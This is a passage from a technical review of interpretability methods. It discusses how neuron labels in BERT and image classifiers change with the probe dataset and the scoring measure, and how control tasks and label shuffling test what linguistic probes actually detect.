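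A list of top examples shows whether the inputs that activate a unit fit its label, but not whether inputs that fit the label activate the unit, so labels that are too broad pass. In an example from Oikarinen and colleagues, a unit responds to pictures of two dogs and a cat but not to a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The label "animal" fits every picture that activates the unit, so it scores as well as the correct label, "pet".

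The same could be true of neuron 221. Suppose that 3,000 (an invented number) of the question-answering sentences began with a date. "Begins with a date" would fit all ten top sentences even if the other 2,990 had ordinary activations. The label would then be almost useless for predicting the neuron's activation, and an analyst could discover this by checking those other sentences, without a second corpus.

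One remedy is to sample from the whole range of activations. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), a study of sparse autoencoders trained on text from a single domain, takes examples evenly from each tenth of a feature's range before generating an explanation.

This probably would not have prevented the BERT illusion, though. The token counts already used every sentence in each corpus, and most trends still did not carry over to other corpora. Reading only the top examples makes it easy to choose a bad label, but even a label that fits all of one corpus may not fit another.

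*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a paper on a different interpretability illusion, attributes the BERT results to subtle polysemanticity. In this explanation, neuron 221 responds to several things, and each corpus happens to contain strong examples of only some of them. The explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
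|---|---|
| Corpora occupy separate regions | Two random halves of one corpus usually give the same pattern, and different corpora do not |
| Nearby sentences resemble each other | Random directions produce patterns about as often as neurons |
| Annotator error | Annotators who do not know the source find as many patterns in random sentences |
| Only top examples examined | The label fails within the same corpus, on sentences that fit it but are not in the top ten |
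| Polysemantic neuron | New sentences about song titles activate neuron 221 strongly, whatever kind of text they come from |

An analyst could easily check the last prediction by writing sentences about song titles in the style of Wikipedia and seeing whether neuron 221 responds to them as strongly as it did to the Quora questions.

### Later models and learned features

Many researchers still begin with the examples that activate a neuron most strongly. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system for explaining neurons in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, collects strongly activating passages from both chat logs and web pages and can assign each neuron more than one meaning. Pooling sources is better than using one, but it can hide differences between them. In BERT, the activation ranges of the top ten sentences from each of two corpora overlapped in only 38 per cent of cases. In the other cases, every top-ten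 sentence from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence from the other, so a pooled top ten would have left out one corpus entirely.

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that their work on GPT-2 and Pythia models may avoid the illusion. They study neurons whose output weights strongly favour one particular next word, such as "only", so they can label each neuron from its weights without using a corpus. They do use text to explain when attention heads activate these neurons, taking the 20 prompts from the Pile that activate each neuron most strongly. Each neuron's prompts typically came from three to five of the Pile's component collections, and never from just one. That is reassuring, but they did not compare explanations across corpora, and they concede that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's activation peaks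 only in one kind of text.

The closest thing to a replication studied features learned by sparse autoencoders. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) took about 250 of these features from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They had another model explain and score the same features separately on the Pile, C4 web text, Wikipedia and GitHub code. The average scores barely changed across the four datasets. On Pythia, the average for the most stable measure, which tests whether an explanation can pick out the passages that activate the feature, stayed between 0.66 and 0.69.

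The scores of individual features were much less stable. Lasting differences between features accounted for only 15 per cent of the variation in that measure on Pythia and 41 per cent on Apertus. On another measure, the ten features that scored best on the Pile and the ten that scored best on C4 overlapped no more than chance would predict, even though both are general collections. The wording of the explanations remained similar across corpora, unlike the patterns in BERT. But the study measured this similarity with automatic scores, which tend to be high for any two short descriptions in the same style.

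These results resemble the BERT illusion, but much of the apparent effect of the corpus may be sampling noise. When van der Ben and colleagues drew new examples from the same corpus, the scores were about as unstable on Pythia (18 per cent) as when the corpus changed, and less stable on Apertus (7 per cent). Bolukbasi and colleagues made no such comparison, so some of the 2.5 patterns per neuron might also have appeared between two halves of the same corpus.

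Comparisons with random baselines raise doubts about learned features, as they did about BERT neurons. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built sparse autoencoders whose feature directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Some of the scores were close to those for trained models. Even these features may have tracked something real, since a random network still passes on simple information about its input. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a feature captures something the model has learned.

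Averaging over many inputs seems to give steadier results than reading the few that activate a neuron most. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) measured how 147,456 neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, respond to 188 elements of the Python language, such as the "for" loop. For each element, he generated 720 prompts that used it and 720 that contained the same word in another role, for instance inside a comment, and recorded the difference in each neuron's average activation. He then repeated this with new surrounding code and got nearly identical results, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.986 (1 means the same pattern across all the neurons).

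Changing the mix of surrounding code, such as how deeply the loops were nested, moved the results 2.34 times as far as drawing new prompts did. The cosine similarity was still roughly 0.92, so the choice of inputs had a measurable effect but left most of the pattern in place. The ratio is probably somewhat too high, because both draws reused the same basic code fragments, which understated the noise. All the prompts were Python code, which varies far less than text ranging from Quora questions to novels.

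## Image-network units labelled with two datasets and scored by several measures

For image classifiers, a program can replace the annotators who looked for patterns in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study. Bau and colleagues' Network Dissection labels each unit with the concept whose outlined regions in the images best overlap the areas where the unit responds most strongly. The label still depends on the dataset's images and its list of concepts.

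### How Network Dissection chooses a label

Bau and colleagues built a dataset called Broden from five collections of labelled pictures. It has more than a thousand concepts, including 584 kinds of object and 468 kinds of scene, but only 47 textures and 11 colours. Their program can label a unit only with a concept from this list. In the fourth layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, people described the image patches that most strongly activated one unit as horizontal lines, while the program labelled the unit "crosswalk".

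Bau and colleagues took the AlexNet units that people could interpret and asked raters whether a label described most of the highlighted patches. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71 per cent of the program's labels and 91 per cent of labels that people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. The program's labels fit less well there because early layers respond mostly to colours and textures, and Broden has too few colour and texture categories to describe these layers.

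The results also depend on which pictures are used. The top 0.5 per cent of a unit's activations always count as strong, so a unit that responds to horses would have strong responses even in a collection of kitchen photographs, and the program would look for the kitchen object that best matched them. The program also scores each concept only on pictures with labels of the same type. Texture labels come from a separate collection, so a unit's scores for "striped" and "bus" come from different pictures, and the program simply picks the higher one.

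### One classifier labelled from ADE20k and from Pascal

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, labelled the same units twice. Their network sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or corn field. They ran Network Dissection once with ADE20k (19,733 pictures) and once with Pascal (10,103 pictures), both of which are parts of Broden. On both datasets, 123 units had a label that passed the 0.04 cutoff. Here are some of them, with their overlap scores:

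| Unit | Label from ADE20k | Score | Label from Pascal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | car | 0.218 | car | 0.156 |
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 318 | computer | 0.079 | TV | 0.251 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV | 0.086 |

The paper's main text reports that 60 of the 123 units had very different labels, and its supplement reports 69, about half on either count. Deciding whether two labels are similar sometimes takes judgement. "Plant" and "potted plant" are obviously close, but "computer" and "TV", which Ramaswamy and colleagues treat as similar, are less so. Both figures leave out units that passed the cutoff on only one dataset. For those units, the choice of dataset determined whether they were detectors at all.

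The seven units labelled "pool table" with ADE20k got seven different labels with Pascal: airplane, ceiling, horse, food, bird, motorbike and TV. Only three units scored above 0.1 on both datasets. All three kept their labels (car, water and sofa), but three units are too few to establish a rule. A high score on one dataset did not guarantee the same label on the other, since unit 446 scored 0.193 as a pool-table detector with ADE20k and still got a different label with Pascal.

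Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that polysemantic units do not explain the disagreement. If unit 239 were polysemantic, for example, it might respond to both pool tables and horses, and each dataset might bring out one of them. But when they checked the scores of the 69 units for both of their labels, only seven units passed the cutoff for both.

This is probably right for most of the units, but the check can miss things that are rare in a dataset. If horses covered 0.02 per cent of the picture area in ADE20k, a unit that responded strongly to every part of every horse would still score only 0.04 there (0.02 divided by 0.5, the percentage of the area where its response counts as strong). So some of the other 62 units may respond to both things, even if one is too rare in one dataset to pass.

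Pascal and ADE20k contain different kinds of pictures. Dogs appear in 12.0 per cent of Pascal's pictures and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Such differences also affect explanations of the network's output. When Ramaswamy and colleagues predicted that output from the labelled concepts in each picture, "dog" was one of the five most important concepts for "corn field" with Pascal, but not with ADE20k.

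They recommend choosing a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they suggest resetting the network's last layer and retraining it on the probe dataset to reproduce the network's original predictions. In their test, the retrained layer matched 75.7 per cent of those predictions with ADE20k and 63.7 per cent with Pascal. An explanation that uses only the labelled concepts should do no better, because the retrained layer had access to everything the earlier layers had computed. ADE20k therefore seems the better choice for this network, though such an explanation would still miss about a quarter of the predictions.

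### Concept directions and concepts that are hard to learn

A concept can also correspond to a direction in a layer's activity rather than to one unit. The TCAV method finds such a direction by training a linear classifier to separate pictures that contain the concept from pictures that do not. Ramaswamy and colleagues used each dataset to find directions for the same 32 fairly common concepts. They compared the two directions for each concept by cosine similarity, which is 0 for perpendicular directions. The average was about 0.08 (0.078 in the paper's text and 0.087 in its results table), although the classifiers recognized their concepts well.

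For comparison, the cosine similarity between random directions in a layer of 512 units would average 0, with a typical deviation of 0.04. The two directions for a concept are therefore more similar than chance would predict, but only weakly similar. They might still pick out much the same pictures, because many different weightings produce similar predictions when the units' activations are correlated. Training separate classifiers on two halves of ADE20k would show how much of the disagreement arises this way even when the dataset stays the same.

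Explanations in terms of concepts also assume that the concepts are easier to recognize than the scenes they explain. For example, the network is supposed to detect a bed first and infer a bedroom from it. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by training linear classifiers to recognize Broden's concepts from the features of a general image network. On a measure of accuracy that adjusts for base rates, the median concept scored 7.6 per cent, while the median scene class scored 37.5 per cent in the scene classifier. Bathrooms scored 43.3 per cent, higher than any of the five main concepts in one method's explanation of them, including toilets (39.9), showers (18.8) and bathtubs (11.1).

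The comparison favours the scene classes, because the scene classifier learned them from 1.6 million photographs, whereas a concept needed only slightly more than ten examples to be included. The network may still be able to recognize a shower, but the results are a good reason to check that it can before using "shower" to explain anything.

### How base rates change precision

Part of the difference between datasets is simple arithmetic. Suppose a unit fires on 80 per cent of pictures with a dog and 5 per cent of pictures without one. These are its hit rate $h$ and its false-alarm rate $f$. Its precision is the share of dog pictures among all the pictures that activate it, and this also depends on the base rate $\pi$, the share of dog pictures in the dataset:

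$$\text{precision} = \frac{h\pi}{h\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

In Pascal, where 12 per cent of pictures contain a dog, the precision is $0.096/(0.096 + 0.044)$, or 69 per cent. In ADE20k, where 0.5 per cent do, it is $0.004/(0.004 + 0.04975)$, or 7 per cent. An analyst using Pascal might call this a dog unit, even though 93 of every 100 ADE20k pictures that activate it contain no dog.

| Measure | Pascal | ADE20k |
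|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 69% | 7% |
| Precision divided by base rate | 5.7 | 15 |
| Overlap (IoU), counting whole pictures | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Hit rate minus false-alarm rate | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Dividing by the base rate reverses the comparison. In Pascal, a picture that activates the unit is 5.7 times as likely as the average picture to contain a dog, and in ADE20k it is 15 times as likely. In practice, the hit and false-alarm rates would also change between datasets. For example, a unit that confuses dogs with sheep will produce fewer false alarms in a dataset with few sheep.

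Rare concepts also make scores less reliable. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived bounds on the gap between a unit's score on a sample of pictures and its true score. One of the measures they studied is AUROC, the chance that a random picture with the concept activates the unit more than a random picture without it. With $n$ pictures, the error exceeds the following bound with a probability of at most $\delta$:

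$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\,\pi(1-\pi)\,n}}.$$

For dogs, this bound is 3.3 times as wide with ADE20k as with Pascal, even though ADE20k has almost twice as many pictures.

Yan and colleagues also propose a stability check. They draw 100 samples from the probe dataset, allowing repeats, and label the unit on each one. They report enough labels to cover at least 95 of the 100 runs. On the ResNet-50 classifier, Network Dissection was more stable than CLIP-Dissect, a method that matches units to concepts using a model trained on captioned pictures. But all the samples come from one dataset, so unit 239 could be labelled "pool table" in all 100 runs on ADE20k and "horse" in all 100 on Pascal. The method's statistical guarantee also assumes that the right concept is on the list of candidate concepts.

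### The same units under different measures

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, kept the categories fixed and changed the measure. They recorded how about 5,200 units in AlexNet's last three hidden layers responded to 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly. The categories were the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the collection AlexNet had learned from. These were the main measures:

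- Localist selectivity requires every image of a class to activate the unit more than any other image does.
- Precision is the largest share of the 60 most activating images that belongs to a single class. Under a criterion that Bolei Zhou and colleagues used in 2015, a unit above 0.75 is an object detector.
- Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS) compares the unit's mean activation for a class, $\mu_A$, with its mean for all other images, $\mu_{\neg A}$. The score is $(\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A})/(\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A})$.
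- Recall at perfect precision is the share of a class that activates the unit more than any image outside the class.
- Maximum informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, at whichever threshold makes the difference largest.

No unit had localist selectivity. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of 2,239 units had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The highest recall at perfect precision of any unit was 0.08.

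Different measures also picked out different classes for the same unit. For one unit in the last hidden layer, the classes with the highest CCMAS were "maypole" (0.813) and "chainsaw" (0.808), but the most common class among its top images was "orangutan" (14 per cent). CCMAS can mislead because many images do not activate a unit at all. A unit that responds to one photograph of a maypole and to nothing else has a CCMAS of 1 for maypoles, the maximum. A unit that responds strongly to everything, and slightly more to every maypole, can score as low as 0.06.

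Gale and colleagues' main example is a unit that seems to detect monarch butterflies. Its precision is 0.98 and its CCMAS is 0.92. Yet 72 of the 1,241 monarch photographs do not activate it at all, and the rest are spread over its whole range of activation. Gale and colleagues add that only 59 of the monarch photographs, or 5 per cent, are among the 60 images that activate the unit most. That percentage is weak evidence about the unit, because even 60 monarchs would be only 4.8 per cent of the 1,241.

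The unit's maximum informedness is 0.82, but more than 99 per cent of the images above the corresponding threshold are not monarchs. This proportion is 1 minus the precision at that threshold, so it depends on the base rate, and monarchs make up only 0.17 per cent of the photographs. Gale and colleagues present it as a very high false-alarm rate, which is a different measure.

If the unit had a hit rate of 94 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 12 per cent, its informedness would be 0.82. It would respond to about 1,170 images of monarchs and 86,000 other images, so almost 99 per cent of the images that activated it would not show monarchs. If half of the photographs showed monarchs, that share would be 11 per cent at the same rates.

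Recall at perfect precision is also a severe test. A single odd photograph among 720,000 can set the threshold, and adding photographs from other classes can lower the score but never raise it. So Gale and colleagues' conclusion that these networks learn no object detectors depends partly on how strictly they define a detector, as they acknowledge. They are right that "monarch detector" is a misleading label, because it suggests that the picture probably shows a monarch whenever the unit is clearly active, which is usually false with ImageNet's mix of classes.

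They also examined units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors in two later classifiers, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. Their test set had 100,000 ImageNet photographs, including 300 of school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses.

| Network and unit | Overlap with buses in Broden | Buses among the top 100 ImageNet images | CCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (scenes), 824 | 0.17 | 27% | 0.55 |
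| VGG-16 (scenes), 191 | 0.15 | 45% | 0.78 |
| GoogLeNet (objects), 494 | 0.11 | 0% | 0.52 |
| GoogLeNet (objects), 582 | 0.08 | 58% | 0.70 |
| VGG-16 (scenes), 131 | 0.04 | 8% | 0.80 |

Unit 494 has the highest overlap with buses of any unit in its network, but none of its top 100 images is labelled as a bus. These results differ in dataset as well as measure. The overlap scores use outlined regions in Broden, while the other scores use ImageNet, which has one label for each whole photograph. If a unit responds to a bus in the background of a picture labelled "traffic light", the response counts as a false alarm. A score of 58 per cent is too low for the 0.75 criterion but almost 200 times the base rate. None of these scores shows whether the network needs the unit to recognize buses; ablation would test that.

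### Which measures notice a wrong label

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by altering labels. In the missing-labels test, they took a unit's correct or best-fitting label and randomly deleted half of its positive examples, as if "pet" applied to only half of all pets. In the extra-labels test, they added random inputs to the label until it had twice as many positive examples. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. A measure passed if the score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90 per cent of units in each test, both in real networks and in simulated units that match a concept perfectly.

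Only five measures passed: IoU, the F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve. For two of these and five measures that failed, the table gives the share of units in real networks whose score dropped.

| Measure | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |
| Share of activating inputs that fit the label | 99% | 0% |
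| Share of fitting inputs that activate the unit | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| Average of hit rate and correct-rejection rate | 64% | 99% |
| Difference in mean activation | 60% | 99% |

Gale and colleagues use "precision" for the share of activating inputs that fit the label. Oikarinen and colleagues call this share "recall" because they treat the unit's activity as the truth and the label as a prediction of it. Readers comparing the two papers need to swap the terms.

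Most failures come from rare concepts. If a perfect label fits 0.1 per cent of inputs, deleting half of its examples lowers the accuracy from 1 to 0.9995, a drop too small to count. Informedness has the same weakness because it is a rescaled average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate (1 minus the false-alarm rate). If a unit fired on all of ImageNet's monarch butterflies and nothing else, a label that covered only half of the monarchs would have an informedness of 0.999.

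IoU and the F1 score penalize labels that are too broad or too narrow, but both change with the base rate, as IoU did between Pascal and ADE20k in the dog example. Informedness stayed the same in that example, but it barely penalizes labels that are too narrow. The simplest solution is for analysts to publish the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate. Readers can then calculate all of these measures and estimate them for a dataset with a different base rate.

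Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on units whose function they knew, mostly output units trained to identify particular classes. Correlation was best at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones, with an average score of 0.88 out of 1. IoU and F1 scored 0.81, and the share of activating inputs that fit the label scored 0.67. The correct label was always on the list for these units, but it may not be for a hidden unit, in which case even a good measure can only yield the best of the wrong labels. Network Dissection produced the conflicting labels for ADE20k and Pascal even though it uses IoU, which passed both tests.

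### Logical combinations and open vocabularies

Labels that combine concepts might fit units better than single concepts do. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) allowed labels that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. The search starts from single concepts, keeps the ten best formulas, extends each one by another concept, and repeats. For a scene classifier, tested with ADE20k pictures and 1,105 concepts, the average overlap rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. One unit had the single-concept label "bullring", with an overlap of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula includes pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields, excludes football fields, and has an overlap of 0.17, so "sports fields" would be a much better label for the unit.

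Some of this improvement is automatic. A program that may use up to ten concepts can still choose the best single one, so allowing longer formulas cannot lower the best score, just as splitting categories cannot lower a divergence. There are also so many possible formulas that some will match a unit's activations by chance. Scoring each formula on new pictures would show how much of the improvement generalizes.

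The combinations still use only concepts from the dataset's list. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 69 per cent had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31 per cent responded to at least some unrelated things. One of the meaningful units, with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", seems to respond to vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. An analyst who saw only the formula would probably call the unit polysemantic. A unit in Ramaswamy and colleagues' classifier, labelled "cradle" using ADE20k and "bus" using Pascal, may also respond to a concept that neither list contains.

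The search procedure also affects the label. The usual search keeps only the best few formulas at each step, so it can miss the best one overall. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) developed a method that always finds the best formula within the limits they set. They found that when concepts overlap, 10 to 40 per cent of the formulas from the usual search were not the best.

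Open-vocabulary methods don't need a fixed list of concepts. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) describes a system in which the user types in any concepts, and a segmentation model (a network that outlines objects in pictures) marks where each one appears. The program then searches for the best logical formula as before. On ADE20k, the overlap scores were about as good as those from human outlines.

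The labels often differed, even though both methods used ADE20k's list of concepts. For the units' highest activations, only 56 per cent of the concepts in the formulas were the same. One unit was labelled "CD player" with human outlines and "video player" with the segmentation model's. Both labels probably refer to the same kind of box, but in other cases the model was wrong, such as when it marked vertical tanks as arcade machines. With an open vocabulary, the label therefore depends on the segmentation model's mistakes as well as on the user's choice of words.

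The labelling program helps when no suitable human labels exist. La Rosa and Gilpin studied a bird species classifier, first labelling its units with ADE20k, a dataset in which people had outlined the objects. Some of the best-scoring labels were "pool table", with an overlap of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22, although the network had learned only from pictures of birds. They then gave the program bird pictures and a list of species, colours and body parts. A group of 100 participants rated the resulting labels 4.3 out of 5 for relevance to the task, compared with 1.5 for the ADE20k labels. These ratings do not show that the labels are correct, because a colour label will seem relevant to a bird classifier whatever the unit does.

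Users can also correct the list of concepts. One unit in the scene classifier responded to shop windows, which ADE20k does not label, so its formula consisted of "trade name", "brand name" and similar terms. When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts, the program included them in the formula and the overlap rose. The program keeps an added concept only if it improves the match, but the user still has to decide what to add by spotting a pattern in the pictures that activate the unit, as the annotators did with BERT.

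## Part-of-speech probes compared with probes for random labels

Network Dissection labels one unit at a time. A probe can combine all the units in a layer, so it can find a category that the network spreads over many of them. But if the activations still identify each input, a flexible enough probe with enough training examples can learn any labels for those inputs, even random ones.

A probe can easily score well on parts of speech, such as noun and verb, by memorizing each word's usual tag, even if nothing in the network distinguishes nouns from verbs. For example, "kitchen" is nearly always a noun, so a probe could identify the word from the activations and apply the tag it learned during its own training.

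Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can perform this way. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model that turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the rest of the sentence.

### How a control task works

Hewitt and Liang used the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences in which annotators have given every word one of 45 tags. Their procedure has four steps:

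1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags drawn more often.
2. Replace the real tags in the text with the random ones. If "run" draws "adjective", it is an adjective in every sentence.
3. Train a new probe of the same design on the random tags, using the same activations.
4. Subtract its accuracy on new sentences from the accuracy of the probe for the real tags.

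They call the random version a control task and the difference in accuracy "selectivity" (this report calls it probe selectivity). The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. It has to guess the tag of any word that was not in its training sentences.

An invented language has three equally common tags, and a test text in it has 100 words. Ten of the words did not appear in the probe's training data. Twenty of the other 90 are words like "run", which are nouns half the time and verbs the other half.

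| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizes one tag per word | 83% | 93% | −10 |
| Detects only the grammatical category | 100% | about 33% | about 67 |

On the real tags, the memorizing probe gets the 70 unambiguous words right, half of the 20 ambiguous ones, and about three of the new ones by luck. It does better on the random tags because each word has only one. The other probe gets every real tag right but does no better than chance on the random ones. Real probes probably combine the two methods.

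### Results for tags and dependency edges

Hewitt and Liang also tested dependency edges, which link each word to the word it grammatically depends on, as "old" depends on "dog" in "the old dog". In the random version, each distinct word follows one of three rules, which attach it to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The simplest probe was linear for tags and bilinear for edges (it scores pairs of words using a single table of weights). The others had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Some differences in the table are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

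| Probe | Tags: real | Tags: random | Probe selectivity | Edges: real | Edges: random | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 | 93.9% | 92.0% | 1.9 |

The three probes predicted real part-of-speech tags equally well. Those with hidden layers learned random tags almost as well, so their 97.3 per cent accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe got 71.2 per cent of the random tags right.

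Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by randomly switching off some of their inputs during training, did not reliably help the probes with hidden layers. Shrinking the single hidden layer to ten units worked much better, raising selectivity for tags from 4.5 to 16.6 while lowering accuracy by only 0.1 points.

The figures for tags and edges are not comparable. A random edge rule is chosen from three options and a random tag from 45, so the random edges are probably easier to learn, which lowers probe selectivity.

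The choice of score also affects which layer seems to represent parts of speech best. These are the results for the linear probe:

| Source of the activations | Real tags | Random tags | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained layers on top of ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The first layer has the highest part-of-speech accuracy, and the second has the highest probe selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, which is easier to read from that layer. This fits the results, but the second layer's advantage in selectivity comes entirely from its lower accuracy on random tags. That advantage shows that words are harder to recognize from the second layer, not that parts of speech are easier to read.

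### What happens when the network is untrained

Subtracting a probe's accuracy on random tags is a sensible correction if that accuracy depends only on the probe, in which case it should stay the same when the network changes. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by replacing all the weights of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with random ones.

They compared two ordinary probes with their own method, which has no separate classifier. It trains a prefix, a sequence of vectors placed before the text, so that GPT-2 itself produces the tag.

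| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained | Real tags, untrained | Random tags, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |

Accuracy on random tags fell sharply for every method when GPT-2 was untrained, so it depends on the network as well as the probe. This is probably because training makes words easier to recognize from GPT-2's activations, and a probe only needs to recognize a word to predict its random tag. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, untrained layers made random tags easier to learn, but those layers received ELMo's trained word vectors.

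The two kinds of control also rank the methods differently. Prompting has the lowest probe selectivity on the trained model (19.8, against 40.8 for the linear probe), which suggests that it memorizes the most. But on the untrained model it scores barely higher than always guessing the most common tag (12.6 per cent), which suggests that it learns the least on its own.

So a control task measures how well a given probe can memorize words from a given layer, not the probe's contribution alone. This helps in choosing between probes on the same layer and labels. If a probe learns random tags almost as well as real ones, its accuracy is poor evidence that the layer represents parts of speech. But this result isn't evidence that the layer lacks them, because a simpler probe on the same layer may have much higher selectivity, as happened with ELMo.

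Comparisons between networks or languages are harder to interpret. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, tested seven language models on six African languages. Probe selectivity for parts of speech was positive in every layer for every language except Igbo. They attribute the exception to how little Igbo and related languages appear in the models' training data. The same result could also arise if Igbo words were easier to memorize.

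Aduah and Meyer compared their probes for the topics of news articles with probes on an untrained network. They did not use control tasks because these assign labels to words. Assigning each article a random topic would not work either, since an article normally appears only once and memorizing its topic would not help with new articles.

### Shuffling labels within groups

Another control shuffles the labels among the examples. Full shuffling breaks every link between labels and inputs, including links unrelated to the category under study. A structured control preserves one of these unrelated links, so that the analyst can see how well the probe can predict the labels from that link alone.

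Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used two such controls in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They studied chains of thought, the reasoning steps that a language model writes before its answer. At each position in a chain, they copied the hidden state (the model's activations at that token) into a run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the answer was correct and "failed" if it was not, then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the state.

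Earlier states recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could decode a state's position and predict the usual result for that position without detecting anything about whether that particular state helps.

Suppose that 60 of 100 early states recover the answer and 20 of 100 late states do. A probe that uses only whether a state is early or late has an AUROC of 0.71, which is the probability that it ranks a recovering state above a failed one, counting ties as half. If the analyst shuffles all 200 labels, the AUROC falls to about 0.50, so the probe seems to have a selectivity of 0.21. If the analyst instead shuffles the labels separately within the early and late states, 60 early and 20 late states still have the label "recovering", so the control AUROC is also 0.71 and the selectivity is zero.

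Mehrafarin and Konstas ran this within-position control on 25 reasoning tasks. In their other control, they assigned each position one random label, shared by all states at that position, so a probe could learn the labels only by recognizing positions. This is like Hewitt and Liang's random tags, but with positions instead of words.

| Average AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
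| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

Full shuffling should give an AUROC of about 0.5, so using it as the control would add roughly 0.05 to the Llama probes' selectivity that they could have achieved from position alone. The remaining 0.284 is strong evidence that they detect something other than position. Selectivity against the within-position control was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model, but this test is easy to pass. One Qwen probe passed with an AUROC of 0.524, which is close to chance.

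The within-position control also randomizes which questions have recovering states, so a probe that only detected easy questions would pass it. Shuffling the labels within each question would test for this, because each question would keep its success rate.

The right grouping depends on what else the probe might be using. *Refit the Probe* (2026) covers tasks in which a network must track a changing state, such as the nesting of brackets. Its control gives each sequence all the labels from another sequence, in order, which preserves how labels change over time. For brackets, the control probes were right about 24 per cent of the time, no better than guessing from position, while the real probes were always right. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) shuffles labels within each person's brain recordings, so each person keeps the same mix of labels.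 On one dataset, the score fell from 0.793 to an average of 0.502. The paper warns that passing this test does not exclude other confounding factors.

One such factor is the wording of the input. Shuffling the labels cannot test for this, because it also breaks the link between labels and wording. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) pairs shuffled labels with a control that predicts the real labels from short strings of characters in the text, without using the language model. If the text alone predicts the labels as well as the activations do, the probe may only be picking up the wording.

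### Competing category sets that both do well

A category set that beats random labels is better than an arbitrary one, but another set that the analyst did not try may be better still. The network may also group its inputs in some other way.

Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, compared three ways to label who did what to whom in the same sentences. In "Mary bought a book", PropBank gives Mary a numbered role, VerbNet calls her an agent, and FrameNet calls her a buyer. A simple probe on a multilingual version of BERT predicted all three sets well in English:

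| Category set | English labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PropBank | 5 | 96% |
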